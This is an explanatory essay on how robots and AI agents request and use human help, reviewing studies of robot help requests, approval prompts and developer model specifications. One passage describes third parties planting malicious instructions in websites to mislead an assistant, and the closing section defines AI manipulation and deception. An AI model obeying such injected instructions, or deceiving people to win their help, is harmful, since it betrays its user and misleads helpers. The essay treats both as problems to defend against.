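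Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

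That is plausible, but people who were tired of the prompts would also turn them off. People who dislike the agent are also less likely to reach 750 sessions, so part of the rise may come from those people dropping out. The figures also don't measure how carefully people read the prompts they approved.

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by having users grant permissions in advance. OpenAI does this with dots, agents that run continuously and work across a user's apps. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their dots may do on their own, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Users can then think about permissions once, at a convenient time. The agent still needs a way to stop and ask about anything the rules don't cover.

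### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. In March 2026, OpenAI added that it expects agents to fill in unspecified details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects, so a model that asked about every detail would break the guidance as much as one that never asked.

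The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. For the sales report, the model could produce both sets of quarters instead of asking which the user meant.

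Even when an instruction is clear, the model should also check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise the concern, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

The revision also lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before because it sat at the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz regrets the change. It suits users who want fewer interruptions and understand the risk, but offers less protection to users who turn off the checks because the prompts annoy them.

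Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic trains Claude to ask the user clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The company also argues that an agent can do what its users want only if it knows to stop and ask when it is uncertain or about to make a mistake.

Both companies leave much of the timing to the model's judgement. The clearest time to ask is just before an irreversible action. Deleting the files on a desktop takes C from zero to one in a single step, so a question keeps its full value until just before the deletion and is useless afterward. For slower commitments, such as a report that gradually goes wrong, the model has to judge for itself when to ask. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do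 not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a user cannot assume that an agent will pause where the guidance calls for it.

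## How to word and deliver a request

A willing helper still has to work out what the agent needs, which is hard if they are unfamiliar with the robot or busy with something else. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem with a team of small wheeled robots that assemble an IKEA table. The job has 48 steps and takes about ten minutes without failures, but in the experiments a failure occurred roughly every two minutes. For example, a table leg might slip out of a gripper or lie where no robot could reach it.

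### Choosing words the listener will understand

Before and after each step, the robots' program compares the state of the room with what it should be. If a robot should be holding a leg and isn't, the program works out what a person could do to fix the problem. It then has to put that action into words. Tellex and colleagues compared several methods, which produced these requests when a robot needed one particular leg:

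| Method | Request |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." |
| Sentence that best fits the action | "Give me the white leg." |
| Inverse semantics | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." |

The last two methods use a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an object or an action. The researchers trained it on 326 requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly. Robots had used this kind of model to follow spoken instructions, and inverse semantics runs it in the opposite direction. The robot starts with the action it wants, generates candidate sentences from a small grammar, and picks the one that a listener is most likely to turn into that action. In simplified form:

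score = fit between the sentence and the wanted action ÷ total fit between the sentence and all possible actions

Suppose there are three white legs in the room, and "the white leg" fits each of them with a value of 0.9. Adding "on the black table" multiplies the fit by 0.9 for the leg that is on the table and by 0.1 for the other two. The scores are then:

"the white leg": 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.33

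"the white leg on the black table": 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.82

A robot that considers only how well a phrase fits the leg it wants will choose the shorter phrase, because 0.9 is more than 0.81. Extra words can never improve that fit, since each added phrase multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. Dividing by the total gives the longer phrase the higher score, because it rules out the other legs. If there were only one white leg, both phrases would score 1 and the extra words wouldn't help.

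Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online. They showed people a picture of the scene and a request, and asked which of five videos showed the right response. "Help me" led to the right choice 21% of the time, about the same as guessing. Templates reached 47%, the best-fit method 52% and inverse semantics 64%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand and refined through trials reached 94%. Many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it, and the program's grammar had no phrase like "next to" that would have separated the two.

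In a second experiment, 16 people each worked on an assembly task of their own and helped the robots when asked. Half of them heard only "Please help me" and the other half heard requests from inverse semantics:

| | "Please help me" | Inverse semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Help given without errors | 57% | 78% |
| Average time to help, excluding hand-offs | 33 s | 25 s |
| Problem solved within a minute | 70% | 80% |

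Only the first difference was statistically significant. People could try several things within the minute, so they often solved the problem even after a vague request. But the wasted attempts took up the helper's time, and a robot's records would not show this if they included only whether it got help in the end.

About half the requests asked the person to hand a part directly to a robot, which people found difficult even after practising. Tellex and colleagues suggest the robot could instead ask them to put the part on the floor nearby. A robot that can choose between kinds of help should therefore consider which is easiest to give, as well as which is easiest to describe. Some participants also replied with questions, which the robots could not answer.

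Language models can write much more varied requests than this small grammar allowed, and Liang and colleagues list them among the methods robots now use to generate questions. But the listener may still pick up the wrong leg, even if the request is fluent. A robot could check a draft by giving it to a second model with a picture of the room, then reword it if that model chose the wrong action. This would work only if the second model tended to make mistakes on the same sentences that people misunderstand.

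The idea also applies to clarifying questions. If a software agent finds two customer lists and asks "Which list did you mean?", the user may not know that there are two. If the agent names both files and includes when each was last changed, the question is longer, but the user can answer it without opening the folder.

### Asking politely

A clear request can still annoy the person who hears it. Coelho et al. (2026) explain politeness in requests, following the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka, as a balance between making sure the listener understands and avoiding coercion. In *Somebody help me, please?!*, a design framework based on a review of earlier research, Backhaus and colleagues (2018) illustrate four ways of striking this balance:

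| Strategy | Effect on the listener | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Nothing softens the demand | "Open the door for me" |
| Positive politeness | Pleases the listener | "I am transporting your papers, help me with the door" |
| Negative politeness | Avoids imposing | "Would you mind opening the door for me?" |
| Indirect request | Leaves the listener to infer the request | "The door is blocking my way." |

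*Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) compared politeness strategies in an online survey that also varied the robot's familiarity, its social status and the size of the favour. Positive politeness worked best, but the survey only measured what people said they would do. The result also may not apply to passers-by in the street. In the table's example, "your papers" reminds a user that they will benefit from helping, but the robot isn't carrying anything for a passer-by.

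Srinivasan and Takayama also ran an experiment with a physical robot. According to Liang and colleagues, people helped faster when they thought the robot was acting on its own than when they thought somebody was operating it.

Politeness may affect how people feel about a robot more than what they do for it. Backhaus and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people found a polite robot warmer than a direct one but performed the task no better with it.

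*Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* tested wording on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology stood a NAO, a small humanoid robot, by a public door on the campus. They controlled it from behind a glass wall, and it greeted 45 passers-by, pointed at the door and asked for help in one of three ways:

| Wording | People who opened the door | People who found the request clear |
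|---|---|---|
| Polite: "Can you open the door for me please?" | 8 of 15 | 80% |
| Friendly: "You seem taller than me! Would you open the door for me?" | 7 of 15 | 94% |
| Indirect: "I cannot reach the door and it is blocking my way" | 4 of 15 | 66% |

The differences in how many people helped could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). The researchers would have needed about 50 people for each wording to reliably detect a real difference as large as the one between the polite and indirect wordings. They also used each wording on a different day, and the polite one in the morning instead of over lunch, so the results could reflect how hurried people were. The experiment provides somewhat better evidence about what people thought of the requests. Everyone who heard the polite request called it rational, compared with 53% of those who heard the indirect one.

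What counts as polite also varies between cultures. In *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, a field experiment with passers-by, people helped for longer when the robot adapted its behaviour to their culture than when its behaviour didn't match their culture. A robot's face and lights can undercut its words. *Communicating Robotic Help Requests* gives the example of a robot that makes a polite request while looking as if it is concentrating on a task, which a listener could take as passive-aggressive.

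### Giving a reason

The indirect request in Florida gave a reason without saying what the robot wanted. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (Cameron, Loh and colleagues, 2016) tested reasons that came with a clear request. Its 364 participants watched a 90-second video of a robot guide that leads a visitor through a building and needs someone to press the lift buttons. In the four versions of the video, the robot stated its limitations, its intentions, both or neither. For example, it could add "I can't quite reach the buttons" (a limitation) or "to call the lift" (an intention) to the request "Please press the down button".

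Stating limitations had several effects:

- Average liking for the robot rose from 3.24 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.
- Ambiguity about whether, when, how and why to help fell from 3.52 to 1.87 on a seven-point scale.
- Willingness to use the robot rose from 4.26 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale.

Trust did not change significantly. Stating intentions made people like the robot slightly more but had no significant effect on their willingness to use it. When the robot stated only its intentions, people found the situation more ambiguous than when it gave no reason. They may already have understood that pressing the button calls the lift, but not why the robot couldn't press it.

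Despite the paper's title, Cameron and colleagues asked about people's willingness to use the robot, for instance in an unfamiliar building, and did not measure assistance. Nobody in the experiment had a chance to press a button. Backhaus and colleagues' review nevertheless reports the result as an increase in willingness to help. The lines about limitations, such as "good thing you're here to do that for me", were also friendlier than the others. The analysis linked the increase in willingness to liking and not to reduced ambiguity, so a friendly line that gave no reason might have worked as well.

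The Florida experiment provides indirect evidence that some people want an explanation. Among people who did not open the door, 73% said they would have liked more information about the robot's abilities or what it would do next, compared with 32% of those who opened it. But they answered after deciding whether to help, so some who walked past may have said they wanted more information as an excuse. Some of the people who didn't want more information said it would take too long.

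Giving a reason too often can also make a robot seem less capable. Backhaus and colleagues advise against robots repeatedly blaming themselves for their limitations, because this can reduce trust. If the same person presses the lift button for a robot every morning, the robot doesn't need to explain each time that it has no arms.

### Getting attention and asking again

A robot has to get a person's attention before it can ask for help. *Initiating interactions in order to get help* (Fischer, Soto and colleagues, 2014) compared a robot that began with a spoken greeting with one that began with a sound. Both then used a gesture to ask for help with a task. The greeting held people's attention better and made the robot seem friendlier, but it had little effect on whether they helped, which depended more on what they were doing at the time and how easily they could read the gesture. A greeting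 is therefore worth including, but the robot also needs to make its request clear and choose a good moment to ask.

*Help, Anyone?* tested what happens when a robot keeps breaking down. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze had 19 pairs of people build Lego models while a robot carried bricks and instructions between their desks. A researcher in the next room controlled it. During the second of three rounds, every other movement went wrong, and the robot said one of three things:

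- "I am lost. Can somebody please push me back into my docking station?"
- "I was expecting to find you here", followed by an invitation to push it the right way.
- "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle."

Each of the robot's requests stated the problem and the remedy. The pairs of participants responded to all 112 requests, although one pair ignored the robot until an experimenter came in and told them to follow its instructions. Some people set off to help before the robot had finished speaking. When the robot broke down in ways the researchers hadn't planned, people tried the remedies it had suggested earlier. Only six of the 38 participants said the robot could have been more specific.

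Because the response rate was 100%, it is impossible to tell which line worked best. The results are also weak evidence of how strangers would respond, since these participants were being paid, needed the robot for their task and had watched the experimenter push it at the start. The breakdowns did not significantly lower their ratings of the robot's intelligence or likeability. But they soon found the frequent requests annoying, especially when the robot broke down on the last trip of the task, so a robot may be asking too often even if people always help it.

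### Speech, sad faces and games

A robot can also ask without speaking, which is useful when a passer-by may not hear it over street noise or may not speak its language. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024) had 17 people act out encounters between pedestrians and a delivery robot. The person playing the robot sat in a cardboard box on wheels, hidden behind reflective film, and had to get help without words. The role-plays suggested that a robot could ask for help by addressing a particular person, showing where it is trying to go, and showing emotion.

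The same researchers then compared speech with two alternatives in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 people met a delivery robot that was blocked by them, needed someone to press a traffic-light button, or was stuck and needed a push. It asked for help in one of three ways:

- In the speech condition, which treated helping as work, it said things like "Please push me out of this spot. I am stuck."
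- In the emotion condition, which treated helping as care, it showed an animated sad face.
- In the game condition, it projected a simple video game onto the ground. The stuck robot, for instance, projected Pac-Man in front of itself with ghosts ahead, so that pushing the robot forward meant chasing the ghosts.

Each person experienced all nine combinations, and the robot got help in 209 of the 216 encounters. The useful differences are therefore in people's ratings and comments:

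| | Speech | Sad face | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Highest | Lower than speech | Lower than speech |
| Politeness | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Robot's competence | In between | Lowest | Highest |
| Willingness to push the stuck robot | Lowest | In between | Highest |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one in clarity between the sad face and the game. Games made a significant difference to willingness only when the robot was stuck, the task that required the most effort. Two people said the game took their minds off the pushing. With the other two tasks, people were about equally willing however the robot asked, perhaps because the favours were too small to need an incentive.

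The poor rating for politeness is probably due more to these particular lines than to speech in general. "Please let me pass. I am going to be late" is a direct request with "please" in front, and two participants responded with "How rude!" Eight compared the spoken requests to commands, and seven felt obliged to help. The researchers did not test a softer version such as "Would you mind letting me past?", so it is unclear whether better wording would have closed the gap.

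The sad face led nine participants to feel empathy, but they couldn't tell from it what to do. Some thought the robot had run out of battery or was malfunctioning. Six questioned the robot's abilities and three felt manipulated. On a separate scale of trust based on a robot's capabilities, the sad face scored significantly lower than the game but not significantly lower than speech. The evidence that the sad face makes a robot seem less competent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces trust.

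Games have practical drawbacks. Eight participants complained about the extra effort, such as having to press the traffic-light button several times to finish a game when one press would normally do. Two mistook the projections for advertisements. A game could also distract people from traffic, and its appeal may fade after a few encounters. It seems best suited to rare, laborious favours, and should let people skip the game and help straight away.

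### Asking one person instead of a crowd

When people in a group each leave a job to the others, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. In a related problem, pluralistic ignorance, nobody is sure that help is needed, and each person takes the others' inaction as a sign that it isn't. Backhaus and colleagues recommend that a robot say clearly that it needs help and address one person directly.

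Diffusion of responsibility lowers each person's chance of helping, but a larger group also contains more people who might help. If each of *n* people decides independently and helps with probability *p*, then:

P(somebody helps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A finding that people in groups are individually less likely to help doesn't prove that a robot should avoid groups, because the robot has more people who might help. Suppose someone who is alone with the robot helps 60% of the time. In a group of four, the chance that anyone helps is 76% if each person's chance falls to 30%, and 48% if it falls to 15%. The robot does worse with the group only if each person's chance falls below about 20%. The finding does suggest that the robot can gain by singling somebody out, because that person can no longer leave the job to others. If they refuse, the robot can ask the next person.

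The evidence that addressing one person works for robots is mostly indirect. Backhaus and colleagues base their advice on research about how people help each other. Liu, Korbanka and colleagues reported a bystander effect for social robots, which suggests that robots face the same problem, but not that addressing one person solves it. In *Help, Anyone?*, one of the three requests was addressed to "somebody", and people still responded every time. But those pairs had a good way of deciding who should help. Whoever had given the robot its last command helped in 101 of the 112 cases. In nine cases both people got up to help, so an open appeal can also waste a second person's time.

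In the program that Bajones, Weiss and Vincze designed for a follow-up study, the robot turns its head to face the person it has chosen, asks for help and waits for a reaction. If the person doesn't respond or can't solve the problem, the robot asks someone else.

### The parts of a good request

A robot at a lift might say: "Hello, I'm delivering post in this building. Could you press the 'up' button for me? I don't have arms. It takes a few seconds, but it's fine if you're busy." This tells the listener who is asking, what it needs and why, how long the favour takes, and that they can refuse. The experiments support some of these parts much better than others:

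| Part | Evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A greeting held attention in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues but had little effect on helping | Greeting tested, but not a statement of whom the robot works for |
| What it needs | Specific requests reduced errors in both experiments by Tellex and colleagues | Well tested, though with only 16 people in person |
| Why | Stating a limitation made people like the robot more and reduced ambiguity, as Cameron and colleagues found | Tested on video, without measuring help |
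| How long it takes | People were less keen on favours that took more effort | Not tested in these experiments |
| An easy way to refuse | People in virtual reality felt freer to ignore a face or a game than a spoken request | Comments only |

The most important part of a request is what the robot needs, because the other parts are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to do. Identifying the machine that has the problem also helps. One participant in the furniture experiment complained that they couldn't tell which robot was asking.

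A robot can base its time estimate on records of how long earlier helpers took. In the furniture experiment, people took 25 seconds on average to respond to a specific request that didn't involve a hand-off, so "about half a minute" would have been an honest estimate. If the robot understates the time so that more people will agree, they will find out while they are helping.

A robot that gives people an explicit way to refuse may get less help, though none of these experiments measured how much less. But the option avoids the feeling of being ordered around that participants described in virtual reality. Liang and colleagues used a simple version of this in their field study. The robot first asked, "Hi, can I ask for directions?" and named the place it was looking for only if the person agreed. If the person said no or ignored it, the robot did not ask them again.

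Splitting the request this way also keeps it short. Hearing all five parts at once takes a passer-by about ten seconds, which is longer than it takes to press a lift button. The robot can start with a greeting and the request, add the reason in a few words, and keep the rest for someone who hesitates or asks. In Liang and colleagues' study, the robot didn't say it was making a delivery unless people asked what it was doing.

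## What people give back and how the agent uses it

A helper's answer may be incomplete, wrong or a joke, and sometimes a robot has no other information to rely on. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built the Autonomous City Explorer (ACE) to find out how far a robot could get by relying on such answers. ACE had no map or GPS. The researchers started it outside the university and sent it to the Marienplatz, about 1.5 km away in the city centre.

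### Two robots in Munich

*Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (Zyga, 2009) describes how the robot ACE got directions from passers-by. ACE picked out people by their movement and upright posture, drove up to one and turned its head to face them. It invited the person to touch its screen if they wanted to help, then asked them to face it and point the way. Software read the direction from the person's posture, and ACE thanked them and drove off. In the field trial reported in *Robots asking for directions* (Weiss, Igelsböck and colleagues, 2010), passers-by also marked the robot's target on a still image on the touch screen. Neither method relies on the words "left" and "right", which are easy to confuse when a person and a robot face each other.

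ACE reached the Marienplatz after interacting with 38 people. In a press report, Zyga put the journey at about five hours, for a walk of some twenty minutes. The abstract of the 2010 paper reports that the robot found its way but gives no duration. According to the researchers, ACE made good progress until it reached a busy pedestrian area, where 21 onlookers stopped to inspect and talk to it. The journey therefore took so long partly because the robot was a novelty.

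One set of directions was wrong. ACE followed them until it met an obstacle and had to ask again, and the new directions put it back on course. It had no way to detect the mistake sooner, and the team was working on a program to check whether answers were plausible.

ACE's successor, the Interactive Urban Robot (IURO), had a face with movable eyes, eyebrows, lips and ears, which it wiggled to show that it was listening. It interpreted speech and gestures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iuro Robot Finds Its Way Through Cities, With Your Help*. While developing it, researchers in Salzburg found that it should approach people from the side and that spoken feedback mattered most to the people it approached. It also had a touch screen, which the Center for Human-Computer Interaction's *Human-Robot Interaction in Public Spaces* describes as a backup for reassurance.

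In the final trial, IURO made six runs through the centre of Munich, lasting over 24 hours in total. Weiss, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) report in *The Interactive Urban Robot* that it interacted with about 100 pedestrians and that 36 of these interactions included a full dialogue about the route, or roughly one every 40 minutes. The other encounters were not necessarily refusals, since some people may only have wanted to look at the robot.

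Reuters' *GERMANY* (2012), filmed before that paper appeared, describes how the robot coped with bad answers. IURO could follow up to five steps of directions, and when it calculated that it had arrived, it asked another bystander to confirm this. Its developers said it would always reach its destination eventually unless somebody deliberately misled it. Its only complete failures so far had come from a short circuit or flat batteries. The batteries last five to six hours, which limits how long it can keep trying. One woman who helped IURO told Reuters that she would like it "to be able to do something useful for me".

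A pavement robot no longer needs to ask strangers the way to a famous square. The robot in *WayTrace* (2026) receives a satellite image of its surroundings and directions from Google Maps, and a model that handles images and text chooses its next command. Asking people for directions is still useful where such maps are unavailable, as is often the case inside buildings.

### How people describe a route

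Liang and colleagues studied the directions people gave a robot inside two university buildings. An experimenter remotely drove a videoconferencing robot and asked people the way to places such as lifts, water fountains and lecture halls. In half of the sessions, the robot's screen showed the experimenter's face. In the other half, the screen showed a sound wave and software made the experimenter's voice sound robotic, so the robot seemed autonomous.

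In all, 111 people gave directions and agreed to let the researchers analyse them. Liang and colleagues left out 18 who knew the operator or the project or had taken part before. Because some of the others answered in groups, this left 68 conversations:

| | Operator visible | Apparently autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for directions | 51 | 151 |
| Gave directions | 34 (67%) | 34 (23%) |
| Replies with an essential gesture | 27 | 20 |
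| Replies with a landmark | 17 | 13 |
| Replies with both | 16 | 8 |
| Replies with a distance or angle | 1 | 2 |

People hardly ever used measurements. One person told the robot to turn "130 degrees" and go "about 20 feet", but even that reply continued with ordinary phrases like "make another left". Landmarks appeared in 44% of replies. Gestures appeared in all but two, and in 69% of replies the words were ambiguous without them. "Yeah, that way" means nothing to a robot that only transcribes speech. Some replies combined the two, as when a person pointed to show which of several groups of tables the robot should go around. (The paper's text gives lower percentages for replies with both than its own table of counts, which is the source used here.)

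The destinations were only 2 to 20 metres away, so pointing was often enough. People directing a robot across a campus might point less and name more landmarks. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the directions were correct, so the study doesn't show how often strangers give wrong directions.

People were about three times as likely to answer when they could see the operator. They also offered something extra more often, such as opening a door or walking the robot to its destination (26%, compared with 3% for the apparently autonomous robot). By contrast, Srinivasan and Takayama found that people helped faster when they thought a robot was acting on its own. Liang and colleagues suggest that the task or the type of robot may explain the difference. Their "autonomous" robot also had a black screen whenever the operator wasn't speaking, which may have put people off. Each version was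 tested in only two sessions, on different days, so the time and place could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### When people refuse

Most people who turned the robot down in words did so politely, saying things like "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know". Others ignored it. Liang and colleagues describe only one angry outburst, and it happened with the version that showed the operator's face on a screen, which people were most willing to help. Somebody looked at the face, swore at the "evil robot" and told it to die.

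Some reactions were hard to classify. In one case, the robot approached two people. The first refused and hid from it, while the second started talking to a third person who was passing. The first then joined their conversation, and the second began to give directions. If the robot had left after the first refusal, it would have missed the directions.

The researchers could not analyse the video of people who refused, because those people had not consented. The study therefore shows how often people refused but very little about why, and its findings on language apply only to those willing to answer.

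When someone refuses, a robot should take "no" as final for that request, leave without asking why, and look for someone else. If the person is angry, another polite attempt could easily make things worse, so the robot should move away and report the incident to its operator. "I don't know" may be an honest answer from somebody who would have helped, so a robot that keeps records of who is helpful, like the one Nanavati and colleagues designed, should not count it as unwillingness.

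Silence is harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't respond to a first request has probably declined, but someone who doesn't respond in the middle of a conversation may not have heard. ACE avoided some of this difficulty by having people touch the screen to agree to help, so nobody became a helper by default.

### Completing an incomplete answer

In *The Amazing Race™*, Johansen, Ilyevsky and Siskind (2020) built a robot that finds a numbered room on an unfamiliar floor by asking one person for directions and following them. The robot stores the directions as a list in which each movement needs a stopping point, such as "forward" until "the end of the hall". If something is missing, it puts a blank in the list and asks about the first blank.

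In one conversation, the speech software transcribed "you'll take a lot to the bathroom", presumably a mishearing of "a left", so the robot's list of directions had no turn after the end of a hallway. The robot asked, "What do I do after getting to the first end of the hall?" and the person said to take a left. After four more questions, one of them a repeat, the list was complete. Asking about a specific gap takes less of the helper's time than asking them to start again, and it shows them which part the robot missed.

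The robot also has rules for when to repeat, back up or give up:

- If it hears nothing for five seconds, it tells the person so and repeats the question.
- If the person says it has misunderstood, it returns to the previous version of the list.
- If two turns pass without any change to the list, it ends the conversation and follows whatever part is usable.
- If it can't make a consistent list at all, it turns away so that its camera won't pick out the same person again, and looks for someone else.

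Johansen and colleagues tested the robot on 12 floors that were new to it, with 13 volunteers who had never used it. The robot found the right room in 40 of 52 trials. It succeeded without any part of the process failing in only three trials, so most of its success came from recovering and trying again. It held an average of 3.5 conversations per trial. The volunteers had agreed to wait where the robot would come across them, but people in public would not have agreed to this. If only 23% of people answered, as with Liang and colleagues' apparently autonomous robot, the robot would need to approach about 15 people to have 3.5 conversations.

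The volunteers often used gestures, distances and objects that the robot could not interpret. Because many replies depend on pointing, a robot that takes directions should be able to see where people point. A robot that can't do this could ask, "Is that to my left or my right?"

Directions also need to make sense after the robot has turned a corner. In *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns each reply into a short note that replaces "left" and "behind you" with compass directions on the robot's map. If a reply is irrelevant or nobody answers, the note records that the robot learned nothing.

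### Checking a confident stranger

A robot can test directions while it follows them. If Johansen and colleagues' robot reaches the end of a hallway without finding the junction it was told to expect, it spins around once to make sure, then abandons the directions and looks for another person. At the end of the route, it reads the door labels to check that it has arrived. This check sometimes failed. In one trial, the robot read a poster advertising an event in the room it was looking for and wrongly concluded that it had arrived.

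Chandaka and colleagues' robot compares people's answers with signs and the pattern of room numbers. It found the right room in 7 of 12 trials in real buildings, compared with 1 of 12 when it could use neither signs nor people. That comparison removed both sources at once, so it doesn't show how much people's answers contributed on their own. The researchers identified 15 causes for the five failed trials, and 2 of them (13%) were incorrect information from people. Most of the others were errors in detecting objects or reasoning about the map. The researchers had stationed one or two actors in the building to answer the robot, so the 13% figure may not apply to ordinary strangers.

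The robot does not consider which person is likely to know more. In the researchers' simulated hospital, nurses know where every area is, while patients know only the rough direction of the waiting and public service areas. A better system would give the nurse's answer more weight when a nurse and a patient disagree.

Suppose a robot thinks a room is equally likely to be to the left or the right, and strangers give correct directions 80% of the time. If one stranger says "left", the probability of left rises to 80%. If a second stranger independently agrees, it rises to 94%, and if the second disagrees, it drops back to 50%. If the robot has asked only the first stranger and then sees a sign pointing right, and such signs are correct 99% of the time, the probability of left falls from 80% to about 4%. Two friends standing together provide less evidence than two independent strangers, because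 one may be agreeing with the other.

A confident tone shouldn't change these numbers much unless the robot has evidence that confident people are right more often. Someone playing a joke can sound sure. The robot can catch wrong directions early by asking what it will pass on the way. If the person mentions vending machines and there are none, the robot will discover the problem after a few metres instead of at the far end of the building. The extra question is worth asking on a long route, but if the room is supposed to be around the next corner, the robot should just go and look.

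Software agents can also check what people tell them. If the user's colleague says that a particular customer list is the current one, the agent can check when it was last changed. If that was two years ago, the agent should tell the user about the conflict before sending anything to the people on the list.

### What a bystander cannot authorise

Suppose a delivery robot asks where Dr Meyer's office is, and a man in the corridor replies, "She's gone home. Just give me the parcel." The robot can use his claim that she has gone home, for instance by checking whether her office is empty and telling the user. It should not follow his instruction, because the user asked it to deliver the parcel to Dr Meyer and the man has no authority to change that. He may be her assistant, but he may also want the parcel for himself.

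AI companies draw a similar line for language models. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that a third party can mislead an assistant into pursuing the wrong goal, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. To address this, OpenAI sets out a chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority so that the model can decide which ones apply. A passer-by who answers an agent's question likewise doesn't gain the user's authority.

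Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes the parties whose instructions Claude acts on from other people in a conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude doesn't represent these other people, but it should still be honest and considerate toward them. The constitution also directs Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take them into account but follow the user's guidance in deciding what to do.

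Anthropic asks Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock new behaviour than with those that ask for more caution. If someone claims without proof to speak for the company running the service and asks Claude to stop swearing, Claude can comply, because it would do so for any user. By the same reasoning, a robot should stop when a stranger shouts that the floor ahead is wet, but should not enter a locked laboratory just because a stranger says it's fine. Somebody could abuse this by repeatedly telling the robot to stop, but the robot can then report the delay to its user, and a delay is usually easier to put right than an unauthorised entry.

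### Confirming the help and ending the exchange

When the help is physical, the robot should decide beforehand what its sensors ought to detect if the action works. After someone presses a lift button, the robot can look for the light around it. After someone frees a wheel, it can compare how far the wheel turns with how far the robot moves. The robot should check before the helper leaves, because they may be able to fix a mistake in seconds. If the wrong button is lit, saying "I need to go up, but the 'down' button is lit" is more useful than repeating the original request.

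The check has to be short, however, because a helper who has pressed the right button shouldn't have to wait for the lift to arrive. The robot should also ask people to stand clear before it tests a freed wheel, since a machine like IURO weighs 160 kg.

A clear ending lets the helper know they can go. Johansen and colleagues' robot closes a completed conversation with "Thanks for your help. Have a great day!" A robot should also thank people whose directions it couldn't understand, because they spent just as much time helping. When someone gives it information, the robot can briefly repeat the most important part before it leaves, for example, "Left at the end of the hall, thank you." The helper can correct any mistake they notice but doesn't have to answer.

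## When a request manipulates or deceives

A request is manipulative if it gets help by bypassing or misleading the helper's judgement about whether to give it. A robot that needs someone to press a lift button could truthfully say "I don't have arms". Falsely saying "They'll scrap me if I'm late" might also work, but it would mislead the helper. A robot that blocks the lift door and repeats its request until somebody gives in may say nothing false, but it bypasses people's judgement by wearing them down.

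Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes it as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. *Trilemma* (2026), which studies agents competing to get their own users a desirable assignment, counts any systematic attempt to make another agent believe something false as deception, whatever the intent. The second definition is easier to apply to a robot because nobody has to determine what the robot intended.

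A designer can check a request by asking whether the helper would still agree if they knew how and why they were being asked. Someone who presses a button because the robot has no arms would still agree, but someone who presses it to save the robot from the scrapyard might not.

### Why a polite request is hard to refuse

Even an honest request puts some pressure on the person who hears it. *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008) compared how often people expected others to agree to a direct request for help with how often others did agree. The requests included filling in a questionnaire and lending a phone. Askers underestimated the likelihood of a yes by as much as 50%. They considered how much trouble it would be for the other person to agree, but overlooked the social consequences of refusing.

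Lake, who later published as Bohns, continued the research. By the time of her review, *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016), participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers and underestimated compliance by 48% on average. Bohns attributes the error to askers not realising how awkward it is to say no. Bohns, Newark and Xu (2016), in *For a Dollar, Would You…?*, add that people often agree to things they would rather not do to escape the discomfort of refusing. Askers also underestimated compliance when they asked strangers to vandalise a library book.

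In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley consider the evidence for the awkwardness explanation inconclusive. They suggest that askers may instead underestimate how much other people want to help. Some of the people who press a lift button for a robot are giving in if Bohns is right, but more of them are glad to do it if Zhao and Epley are right. The robot's records would look the same in either case.

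People tend to underestimate how many strangers will agree to a request made in person, but overestimate how many will agree by email. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. Those who asked in person expected 5.1 people to agree, and 7.2 did. Those who sent emails expected 5.5, and only 0.2 did. A second experiment linked the email senders' mistake to their failure to realise how suspicious an email from a stranger looks.

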